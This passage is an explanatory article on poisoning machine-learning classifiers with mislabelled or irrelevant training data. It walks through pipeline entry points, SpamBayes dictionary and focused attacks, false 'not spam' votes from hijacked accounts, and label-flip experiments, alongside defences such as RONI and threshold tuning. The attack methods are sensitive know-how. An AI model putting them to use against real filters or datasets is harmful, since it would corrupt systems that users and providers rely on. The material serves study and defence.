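# Inadequate data injection: poisoning a model with irrelevant or mislabelled inputs before pre-processing

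## What counts as inadequate data, and where it enters a training pipeline

Inadequate data injection is an attack in which someone adds unsuitable records to a model's training data. Some of these records are mislabelled, and others are irrelevant to the task. The attacker adds them before the model's developers clean the data and convert it into a form that a training program can use. The attack is a crude kind of data poisoning, which means deliberately changing or adding training data to harm the resulting model. An attacker who can get records into the dataset may need no knowledge of the model.

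Most research on poisoning concerns image classifiers, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. To build one, developers gather a training set, a collection of example records, and give each record a label, the category it supposedly belongs to. They also turn each record into features, the measured properties that the model receives as input, such as the average colour of a photo or the number of times a word occurs in an email. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The labels are the algorithm's only standard of correctness, so a wrong label affects the parameters just as a right one does.

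### One photo on its way into a model

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) explain the attack in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* using the example of a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. Suppose a photo of a parrot is about to enter the training set.

Few developers have the time and money to collect and label their own data in a controlled setting, so many download it from the internet or from outside vendors. An outsider can add records at this stage without breaking into anything, for example by putting pictures online with false captions and waiting for a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, to pick them up. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) considers collection typically the most exposed stage. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* mentions a real case in which a group of extremists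 submitted photos of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search.

Next, the photo needs a label, which many companies pay crowd workers to supply. A hostile worker can do damage at this stage without contributing any photos. Hershkovitz notes that such a worker can choose which items to mislabel and mix correct answers with false ones, exploiting platforms that combine several workers' answers on the assumption that workers are reliable. Careless errors also help hide deliberate ones. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers that 3% to 5% of labellers acting together could significantly alter a model's behaviour. This is an extrapolation, because the research measured the quality of workers' responses, not the effect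 of coordinated mislabelling on a model.

Data validation means checking records against stated rules on format, range, source and distribution. For the parrot photo, the rules might require a readable image file of a minimum size from an approved website, none of which would catch a false label. Developers may also apply data sanitisation, which removes or relabels records that look harmful or wrong, usually by a statistical test. The order of these steps varies. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) puts cleaning before labelling, and in that order cleaning cannot catch a wrong label because the labels do not exist yet.

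Pre-processing then turns the raw record into model input. A program shrinks the photo to a standard size, rescales its pixel values, discards duplicates and may extract features. Employees and contractors with access to the data store can add bad records at any point before this step. Someone who controls the pre-processing scripts can also insert them during the conversion, so that they survive later checks. Checks on incoming data do little to stop an insider with that much access.

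Finally, the developer splits the data, trains the model on one part, measures its accuracy on the other (the test set), and puts the model into use if the score is satisfactory. False records added before the split can end up in both parts, so the test may count the model's answers as correct when they repeat the attacker's labels. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020), a survey, therefore recommends a cleaned test set, with labels from a smaller but more trusted source or from human correction. Researchers who study poisoning report clean test accuracy, which is accuracy on test data the attacker has not touched, but a company under attack may not have any such data.

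### Mislabelled and irrelevant inputs

Inadequate data consists of training records that do not match their label or do not belong to the task. A mislabelled input belongs to the task but carries the wrong label, such as a photo of a parrot labelled "dog". An irrelevant input either fits none of the task's labels, such as a photo of a chair labelled "dog", or contains no information about them, such as a completely black frame. The chair example is adapted from *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels*, where a chair is labelled "chihuahua" in a set of dog breeds and so has no correct label.

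Researchers who study faulty labels make much the same distinction under other names. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) separates closed-set noise, where the record's true class is on the dataset's list of classes, from open-set noise, where it is not. In its example, the classes are "cat" and "jasmine", so a cat labelled "jasmine" is closed-set noise, while a zoo map or a cartoon character labelled "cat" is open-set noise. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) keeps these definitions and equates open-set noise with out-of-distribution data, meaning data outside the range the training set covers.

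Whether a record is irrelevant or mislabelled depends on the list of labels as much as on the picture. The chair photo is irrelevant in a dataset of dog breeds, but in a furniture catalogue, under the label "table", it would be merely mislabelled. The difference also determines how the record can be cleaned. Some methods try to infer a record's true label and substitute it. These methods can correct the parrot's label, but they can only give the chair another wrong one, which is why *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* calls them vulnerable to open-set noise. The chair photo has to be removed instead.

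Irrelevant and mislabelled inputs can both enter a dataset without an attacker. People mislabel photos through haste or because the task is hard. Medical data, for example, can be difficult to label even when there are only two classes. An individual honest mistake may be identical to a planted one, but honest errors tend to occur where labellers are tired or the pictures are ambiguous, whereas an attacker can put every false label into the one class that matters. A model that copes with 5% of labels being wrong through honest error may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses which 5% to mislabel.

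A backdoor attack also needs a hidden trigger pattern. In an illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker adds a yellow sticker to a small percentage of the training photos and labels them all "parrot". The trained model classifies ordinary photos correctly but labels anything with a yellow sticker "parrot". To exploit this, the attacker has to present the sticker once the model is in use. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. Inadequate data contains no trigger and causes errors on ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not have to supply any inputs once the model is in use.

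In clean-label poisoning, which is close to the opposite of inadequate data, the labels stay correct and the attacker changes the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model rather than its training data, for instance by putting printed stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misreads it. Removing the bad records and retraining undoes a poisoning attack but does nothing against evasion.

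### What the literature calls it

"Inadequate data injection" is not a standard name. It appears in neither the attack index nor the glossary of the NIST catalogue, and anyone searching for research on the subject will need other terms.

| Usual name | Meaning | Relation to inadequate data |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning (also availability or untargeted poisoning) | Poisoning meant to lower accuracy across the board | The most common purpose of inadequate data |
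| Targeted poisoning | Poisoning meant to cause errors on one class or one chosen input | Mislabelled inputs can serve this purpose too |
| Label flipping (also dirty-label poisoning) | Replacing correct labels with wrong ones and leaving the inputs unchanged | Produces mislabelled inputs |
| Open-set noise, out-of-distribution noise | Records whose true class is not on the list of labels | Irrelevant inputs, usually without an attacker |

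The word "injection" can mislead, because Hershkovitz uses "data-injection attack" for the insertion of wholly fabricated records, often with a trigger that creates a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts fabricated records among "data modification attacks" and also links that group mainly to backdoors.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Injecting inadequate data is a training-stage attack that requires "training data control", the power to insert or modify training samples. Poisoning that degrades the whole model counts as an availability breakdown (NISTAML.013) because the system stops being usable. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs counts as an integrity violation (NISTAML.024) because the system still works but gives the answers the attacker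 wants. Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) is also an integrity violation.

Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as both a simple way to attack availability and an effective targeted attack for anyone who controls the labels. The attacker can insert several samples with the desired label, and the model will learn it. They write that availability poisoning is usually detectable because it causes a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against".

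This scheme has no separate category for irrelevant inputs. It classes a chair labelled "dog" simply as poisoned data, and the more specific terms for such a record come from research on label noise, which mostly covers accidental errors. The evidence on how these records affect a model is therefore split between that research and work on poisoning, which assumes an adversary.

### The attacker's problem

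Researchers write the attacker's aim as a problem on two levels. eCampusOntario's *Attack Method and Examples*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains it as a pair of nested loops. The inner loop is the victim's training, which finds the model that best fits the data, poison included. The outer loop is the attacker's work of adjusting the poison until the resulting model does as badly as possible. Let C be the clean training data, D the added data, T a clean test set and w the model's parameters. The attacker then wants to

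choose D to maximise Error(w(D), T), where w(D) is the w that minimises Loss(w, C ∪ D).

"Loss" measures how poorly the model fits the data, and training tries to reduce it. C ∪ D is the clean data C combined with the added data D. The problem would be trivial without a limit on D, so researchers fix a poisoning rate, which is the share of training records that the attacker controls.

A toy classifier illustrates the two levels. Suppose each photo has a single feature, a score from 0 to 10 for how colourful it is. Training averages the scores in each class, and a new photo gets the label of the class with the nearer average. Ten dog photos average 2 and ten parrot photos average 8, so the dividing line is at 5. Now someone adds five more parrot photos, also averaging 8, but labelled "dog". The "dog" average rises to 4 and the line moves to 6, so the classifier now labels parrots that score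 between 5 and 6 as dogs.

That attack took no calculation. An attacker who worked on the outer problem would find that extreme values do far more damage. One fabricated "dog" with a score of 100 raises the "dog" average to about 10.9, above the parrot average, and the classifier then labels all ten real dogs "parrot". A rule that rejects any score above 10 stops this record but lets the five parrots through. Averages are unusually sensitive to extreme values, and one bad record will rarely ruin a practical model, but the example shows why crude poison can pass a check that stops a more damaging record.

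Injecting inadequate data is a version of the two-level attack that takes little computation, because the attacker optimises little or nothing and flips labels at random or adds whatever pictures are at hand. Solving the full problem takes more computation because a change in D changes the model that training produces, and Cinà and colleagues warn that the computation can be heavy against cutting-edge models. It may also require white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model and its training data. Label flipping works as a black-box attack, with minimal knowledge or none.

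Vassilev and colleagues caution that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to lower a model's overall performance. Cinà and colleagues doubt that it suits many real situations, because the attacker must control a large part of the training data and a high proportion of wrong labels may make the victim suspicious. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) gives examples of simple injection attacks that provably limit how well a model can learn, even though the attacker sees neither the training set nor any parameter of the distribution behind it.

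### Why it matters that the data arrives early

Pre-processing discards information. A raw photo comes with a file name, a source address and its original dimensions, and a person can look at it. After conversion, only a row of numbers and a label may remain. Hershkovitz points out that normalisation (bringing values onto a common scale), deduplication and feature extraction are meant to remove anomalies but may also remove the irregularities that would have revealed tampering. A photo of a chair could pass for one of a brown dog if it is reduced to a summary of its colours. In other cases more is lost, and the extracted features hide the reason a label is wrong. A check that runs only on the converted data therefore has less information to use than one that runs on the raw records.

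The added records can also distort pre-processing, because many of its steps take their settings from the data. For example, if a scaling step sets its range by the smallest and largest values, a few extreme planted records will squeeze the legitimate ones together. Luqman and colleagues observe that tampering at the collection stage carries the error through all later stages, and that cleaning can mislead a model when it discards useful data as unwanted. A filter that removes unusual records estimates what is usual from the dataset, so if most of the photos labelled "dog" show parrots, it may remove the photos of dogs.

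## A spam filter trained on emails full of ordinary words

Anyone can send an email, so a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail accepts training data from strangers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used this to attack SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They added emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to its training set. The emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they were irrelevant inputs because their words are just as common in legitimate mail and don't indicate whether a message is spam.

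### Early attempts to poison spam filters

The programmer Paul Graham popularised statistical spam filtering in a 2002 essay. A filter of this kind, usually called Bayesian, counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail, known as ham, then combines the figures for the words in a new message into a spam score. Spammers responded by padding their messages with ordinary words, a trick that became known as Bayesian poisoning.

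People disagreed about whether poisoning worked, partly according to their commercial interests. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) noted that two companies selling non-Bayesian filters said it did, while Graham and a company with a Bayesian product said it did not. The article separates attacks meant to get spam delivered from attacks meant to make the filter treat innocent words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. Most of the early tests were of the first kind, and many of those were evasion rather than poisoning, because they changed the message but not the filter.

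In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added random words to a short advertisement for anti-spyware software that SpamBayes easily recognised as spam. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 words from a full dictionary, it classified none as legitimate but was unsure about 978. A second filter, CRM114, caught every version. Wittel and Wu left open how retraining a filter on the padded messages would affect legitimate mail.

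Graham-Cumming tested a training attack using spam whose body was a single random string of eight letters. The filter retrained on every message, using its own verdict as the label. The meaningless words diluted the statistics for genuine spam words, and the share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%. The attack took 341,700 junk emails to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical.

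Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, came closest to the later Berkeley attack. They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails and added to each spam email about 100 words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. Precision, the share of messages flagged as spam that really were spam, fell from 0.85 to 0.67, which means that the number of legitimate emails wrongly flagged rose from roughly 87 to 235. The filter also caught slightly more of the spam. In a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words, precision fell from 0.94 to 0.84.

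Stern and colleagues compared the attack to a prisoner's dilemma, because it needs all the biggest senders to pad their messages, but any sender who refuses gets more mail through than the others. They also expected a filter with a long history of clean mail to change slowly. They had poisoned every spam email in the collection, about a sixth of all the messages, and did not consider the attack an immediate danger.

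Retraining looked like a defence at this stage. Graham-Cumming's review cites a 2005 experiment by Lowd and Meek in which it stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training data included poisoned messages. Those attacks were meant to get spam delivered, and a filter retrained on padded spam learns to treat the padding words as signs of spam. A different attacker, who wants the filter to block legitimate mail, might exploit this by padding spam with words that the user's colleagues also write.

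### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes splits the header and body of each email into tokens, which are mostly words. It counts the messages that contain each token and ignores repeats within a message, as Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a word within an email, but can do more damage per email by including more different words.

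For each word w, the filter computes a raw score:

P(w) = (N_S(w)/N_S) / (N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H)

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those emails that contain the word w. The formula divides the share of spam emails containing w by the sum of that share and the share of ham emails containing w. A word scores 0 if it appears only in ham, 1 if it appears only in spam, and 0.5 if it appears in equal shares of both.

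Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and an attacker adds 101 emails that each contain the whole dictionary. The training set now has 5,101 spam emails, and every dictionary word appears in 101 more of them than before.

| Word | Ham emails containing it | Spam emails containing it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10 | 0, then 101 | 0 | 0.91 |
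| Common | 1,000 | 20, then 121 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

For the rare word, the new score is (101/5,101) / (101/5,101 + 10/5,000), or about 0.91, so a word that was a sure sign of ham is now a strong sign of spam. The common word's score hardly moves because the word appears in a thousand legitimate emails. In this example, any word on the attacker's list that was absent from spam and appeared in fewer than about 99 legitimate emails now counts as evidence of spam. These include most surnames, product names and technical terms on the list. A listed word that the user has never received before scores 1, so the next email from a colleague who uses it will look like spam.

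SpamBayes has a safeguard against drawing conclusions from too few emails. It mixes the raw score with a starting guess x:

f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the guess receives. The safeguard does little against this attack because the attacker's emails increase N(w), which reduces the effect of the guess. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the rare word's score still rises from 0.05 to 0.90 as N(w) increases from 10 to 111.

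To classify a new message, the filter takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

I = (1 + H − S)/2, where H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w))

The function χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tokens. S is the same as H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H approaches 1 when the words look like spam, and S approaches 1 when they look like ham. By default, a message is ham if its score I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. If a message contains strong evidence both ways, H and S both fall towards 0 and the score is near 0.5. A legitimate email will probably score near 0.5 if it contains both poisoned rare words and common words that have kept their low scores.

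### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get emails into the training set but had little control over their headers, and that the filter would always treat these emails as spam during training. The second restriction makes the attack easy to carry out. If an organisation retrains on all its mail, it includes the attack emails automatically. Careful labelling by hand doesn't prevent the attack either, because the person doing it will correctly mark the attack emails as spam.

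For an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, the best attack email contains every possible token, because adding a word does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Nelson and colleagues simulated this ideal attack and tried two realistic versions. One used the 98,568 words in the Aspell spelling dictionary. The other used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

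They tested the attacks on a public collection of 92,189 emails, whose legitimate mail came largely from the energy company Enron. They drew 10,000 messages from it, half of them spam, and measured the filter's errors on messages held out from training.

With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in real emails. The simulated ideal attack quickly led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks had little effect on how the filter handled spam, but a spammer can still benefit because people who keep finding their mail in the spam folder are likely to switch the filter off. One sender can carry out the attack alone, which avoids the difficulty that Stern and colleagues had raised.

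The 1% figure, however, understates how much text the attacker had to add. Nelson and colleagues point out that the attack emails make up a much larger share of the words than of the messages. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original 10,000 emails, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. The average attack email was more than 300 times as long as an ordinary one. Even at 1%, roughly three-quarters of the tokens in the training set came from the attacker.

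A crude validation rule would catch emails of that size. Nelson and colleagues accept that a user might check for unusual lengths or word distributions, but say that an attacker could adapt, and they chose not to pursue that arms race. Adapting would take many more emails, though. If the filter refused to learn from any email with more than 300 different words, the attacker would have to send 30,300 emails to put each of the 90,000 Usenet words into 101 of them. That is three times the size of the original inbox. The extra emails would also raise the total count of spam, which dilutes the effect. The rare word in the example would score only 0.59, inside the range that SpamBayes ignores, and the tipping point would drop from about 99 ham emails to about 14. An attacker could do better with a shorter list of well-chosen words, and Nelson and colleagues expected the most frequent Usenet words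 to keep much of the effect in smaller emails.

### Blocking one expected email

An attacker who knows what the victim is about to receive needs far fewer words. In Nelson and colleagues' example of what they call a focused attack, a contractor wants to stop a client from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on these emails, the bid looks like spam to it. The attack is a form of targeted poisoning, and the rest of the client's mail arrives much as before.

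To test the attack, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and gave the simulated attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word in a target correctly. The inbox held 5,000 messages and the attacker sent 300. (The paper gives this as 16% of the training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Partial knowledge was enough because the scores of guessed words rose sharply, while those of the other words fell only slightly.

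The results for smaller attacks are less settled. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the paper reports that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a thesis by one of the same researchers, reports nearly 100% for the same number of emails and share of words in a reworked version of the experiment. In the reworked version, the technical headers of each attack email matched its body. If mismatched headers had kept SpamBayes from reading some of the attack emails properly, that could explain part of the gap. Both versions suggest that the attack works, but the number of emails it needs is uncertain.

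A later experiment on another filter suggests that a small number of attack emails can be enough. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to make a spam filter block the messages that Helios, an online voting system, sends to voters. The invitation contains the password, so a voter who never sees it cannot vote. They wrote 50 attack emails of 115 words each, alternating words from genuine Helios messages with words from typical spam, and trained the filter Bogofilter on them one at a time. In some cases, fewer than 50 pushed a genuine election email above Bogofilter's 99% threshold for spam, even after training on the full Enron collection. The attack emails were as long as an average Helios message, so a length limit would not have stopped them. The experiment assumed that the victim marks every attack email as spam and does not wonder where the invitation has gone.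 Putting the election's address on a list of approved senders would defeat the attack.

### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a form of data sanitisation called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It ignores what an email looks like and measures what training on it does to the filter. For each candidate email, the test works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail as a small training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
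2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
4. Repeat with fresh samples until there are five trials, and average the results.
5. Discard the candidate if the average harm is too large.

The harm is visible because the training set is small. One email among 10,000 barely changes a filter, but adding a dictionary email to about ten spam messages makes every word in the language appear in a sizeable share of the known spam.

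Nelson and colleagues tested seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, along with 120 ordinary spam emails. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those two values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary, and the margin is narrower than a perfect score suggests. Half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, and training on the worst ordinary spam email made the filter lose more than a sixth of its correct classifications of those messages. A filter trained on only 20 messages is erratic. The test also used only spam as its harmless comparison, so it does not show how often RONI would reject unusual but legitimate mail.

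RONI also needs a clean pool of mail to sample from. If 1% of the pool is already poisoned, about 18% of random 20-message samples will contain at least one attack email. Both filters trained on such a sample are already damaged, so another dictionary email may appear to do less harm.

RONI could not tell the focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A dictionary email damages the classification of nearly all legitimate mail, including the validation messages, while a focused email damages that of one message that has not arrived yet. The validation set consists of old mail, little of which mentions the rival company or its products, so a filter trained with the attack email does about as well on it as one trained without. To catch the attack, the defender would need something like the target email in the validation set, which means knowing in advance which message someone wants to block.

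RONI also requires more computation than ordinary training, which processes each new email once. If RONI draws new samples for every candidate, it trains ten small filters on a total of 205 emails and makes 500 classifications before it accepts or rejects a single message. A batch of 10,000 emails would require 100,000 training runs and five million classifications. Reusing the same samples would roughly halve the work. SpamBayes can handle some of this extra computation because it trains by counting words, but a model that takes hours to train could not repeat the procedure for every record.

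### Moving the thresholds

The second defence left the poisoned emails in the training set and changed the filter's score thresholds. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If all scores rise by a similar amount, spam will still rank above ham, and new thresholds could separate the two.

Their dynamic threshold defence trains a filter on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, it then computes

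g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t).

As t increases, more spam falls below it and less ham remains above it, so g rises from 0 towards 1. The stricter version of the defence sets the upper limit for "ham" where g is 0.05 and the lower limit for "spam" where g is 0.95. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

The filter handled legitimate mail much better under this scheme. It never classified legitimate mail as spam at any strength of attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox, so a user would still have had to sort through the spam by hand.

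Judging by the word scores, this is probably because the attack affects messages unevenly. Legitimate emails full of rare words rise a long way, while those made up of common words hardly rise at all. Some legitimate emails therefore end up ranked among the spam, and no threshold can separate the two. The rule for choosing the upper threshold makes this worse, because setting g at 0.95 accepts 19 spam emails below the threshold for each legitimate email above it. In a validation half with 2,500 messages of each kind, about 130 legitimate emails with very high scores are enough to push the threshold above nearly all the spam.

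### False "not spam" reports

Nelson and colleagues let the attacker add only emails labelled as spam. They noted that adding emails labelled as ham could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox. Large webmail services give attackers a way to do this, because their filters learn from users who click "not spam". Clicking that button on a spam email gives the filter a mislabelled input.

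In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of user votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers' machines send for longer before the provider blocked them. A method that grouped accounts by similar behaviour identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

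In the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), a Google researcher who worked on defences against abuse, describes the same tactic against Gmail. Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as not spam to throw the filter off, and there were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered, so the account is good evidence that attackers try this, but it does not show how well the tactic works.

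Bursztein recommends that providers limit how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute, or give each further report from the same user less weight. An attacker then needs to control many accounts, which the hijackers in the 2011 study already did. A provider can also run a new filter silently alongside the old one on the same mail and look for large differences in their results before putting the new one into service.

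Bursztein's last recommendation is a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before launch. Like RONI, it judges training data by its effect on trusted examples, but it requires one test per filter instead of several per email, which is practical for a service of Gmail's size. It should catch a campaign that shifts the filter's verdict on most spam but, like RONI, can miss narrower attacks. A campaign aimed at a single sender's messages will pass unless the golden dataset contains something similar.

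Jonker and colleagues saw a further risk in filters that learn from all users' reports. An attacker could open an account with a popular provider, send poisoned emails to it and report them as spam, which would affect other users without emailing them. The researchers did not try their attack on Gmail because real organisations use Helios for their elections, and even a crude experiment might have trained the shared filter to hide genuine voting emails.

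## Flipped labels in image and sound classifiers

The false "not spam" votes are a form of label flipping, which works on any classifier that learns from labelled examples. A classifier may lose little accuracy when a fifth of its training labels are wrong at random, but far fewer wrong labels could ruin its answers for one class if they are all in that class.

### How many random flips a classifier can take

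Suppose a dataset has 10 classes, one of them parrots, and an attacker assigns random wrong labels to a random fifth of the photos. About 80% of the parrot photos keep the label "parrot", and the other 20% are split among nine wrong labels, about 2% each. A model that gives a new photo the most common label among similar training photos will still label a new parrot photo correctly.

With K classes and a share η of labels flipped evenly, the right label keeps 1 − η of its class and each wrong label gets η/(K − 1). The right label leads as long as

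1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 90% for 10 classes and 50% for two. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved that training can tolerate flips spread evenly across the other labels, up to this limit, if the loss function is symmetric, meaning that the losses for all possible labels of an input always add up to the same total. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) derived the same limit for classifiers that estimate each label's probability and choose the most probable one, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proved it for another family of training objectives. These results assume unlimited training data.

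The limit is much lower if all the flips go from one class to another. If an attacker relabels parrots as dogs, "dog" becomes as common a label for parrots as "parrot" once half of them are relabelled. In a dataset with 10 classes of equal size, that is 5% of all labels, compared with 90% for flips spread evenly. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, it is 0.5% of all labels.

Experiments with neural networks fit this arithmetic well. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 such copies for each image. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, barely more than the 10% expected by chance, but the best network still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. When they skewed the noise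 towards particular wrong labels, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic in their survey, calling deep networks highly susceptible to label flipping because they can fit wrong labels as readily as right ones. This is true of training images, but a network that has fitted many wrong labels can still classify new images correctly.

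Small datasets tolerate fewer wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct examples to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A class with a few hundred examples may therefore fail well before the theoretical limit. They also tested irrelevant inputs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in 10 classes. Photos from a similar dataset, given random CIFAR-10 labels, did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 photos, and images of pure static did none.

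### Random flips on digits and clothes

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested random label flips on simpler models. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in 10 classes. They gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and left the test labels unchanged.

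They compared three models. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both score each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which classifies an image with a series of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
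|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression made 141 more mistakes on the 2,000 test images than it did with clean labels. The random forest made 15 more, a loss of 0.75 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about one point either way for a test set this size. The forest's scores also don't fall steadily as more labels are flipped, and its smallest loss on Fashion-MNIST came at 20%. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed throughout, so small differences in the table mean little,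 but the linear models' losses are too large to dismiss as noise.

### Why the forest lost so little

Logistic regression uses the same weights for every image. Its loss is greatest when it assigns a very low probability to an image's label, so a clear 7 labelled "2" can change the weights a lot, which affects the predictions for every other image. The model can also fit individual mistakes because, with 784 pixels and 10 classes, it has 7,850 parameters, almost as many as there are training images.

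Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, note that the losses used in logistic regression and SVMs both fail the symmetry condition. They then show why trees do better. A tree sends each image down to one of its end points, called leaves, and answers with the most common label among the training images that landed there. If a leaf holds shares p and q of two classes, random flips at rate η change the gap between them to

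(1 − 2η)(p − q).

At a flip rate η of 20%, the gap shrinks to 60% of its former size but keeps its sign, so the leaf gives the same answer. The Gini criterion, a common way to choose the tree's questions, scores each possible question by how well it separates the classes. Random flips multiply every score by (1 − 2η)², which is 0.36 at 20%, so the same question still scores highest.

These proofs need many training images in every leaf. Khan and Abusaqer used the scikit-learn library, which by default keeps splitting each tree until every leaf contains only one label. If they kept this default, each tree fitted many of the wrong labels, and the protection came from combining 100 trees. Breiman (2001) showed in *Random Forests* that a forest's error depends on the accuracy of its individual trees and the correlation between them. Each tree normally trains on a different random sample of images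 and considers a random choice of pixels at each split. Wrong labels scattered at random therefore probably cause different trees to make different mistakes, which the other trees outvote.

Flipping labels to the same wrong class would push many trees towards the same mistake. In a separate backdoor experiment, Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white square on some training images and labelled them all as class 0. The forests then assigned at least 99% of stamped test images to class 0, while their accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Khan and Abusaqer therefore warn against treating random forests as robust to poisoning in general.

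### Trucks labelled as cars

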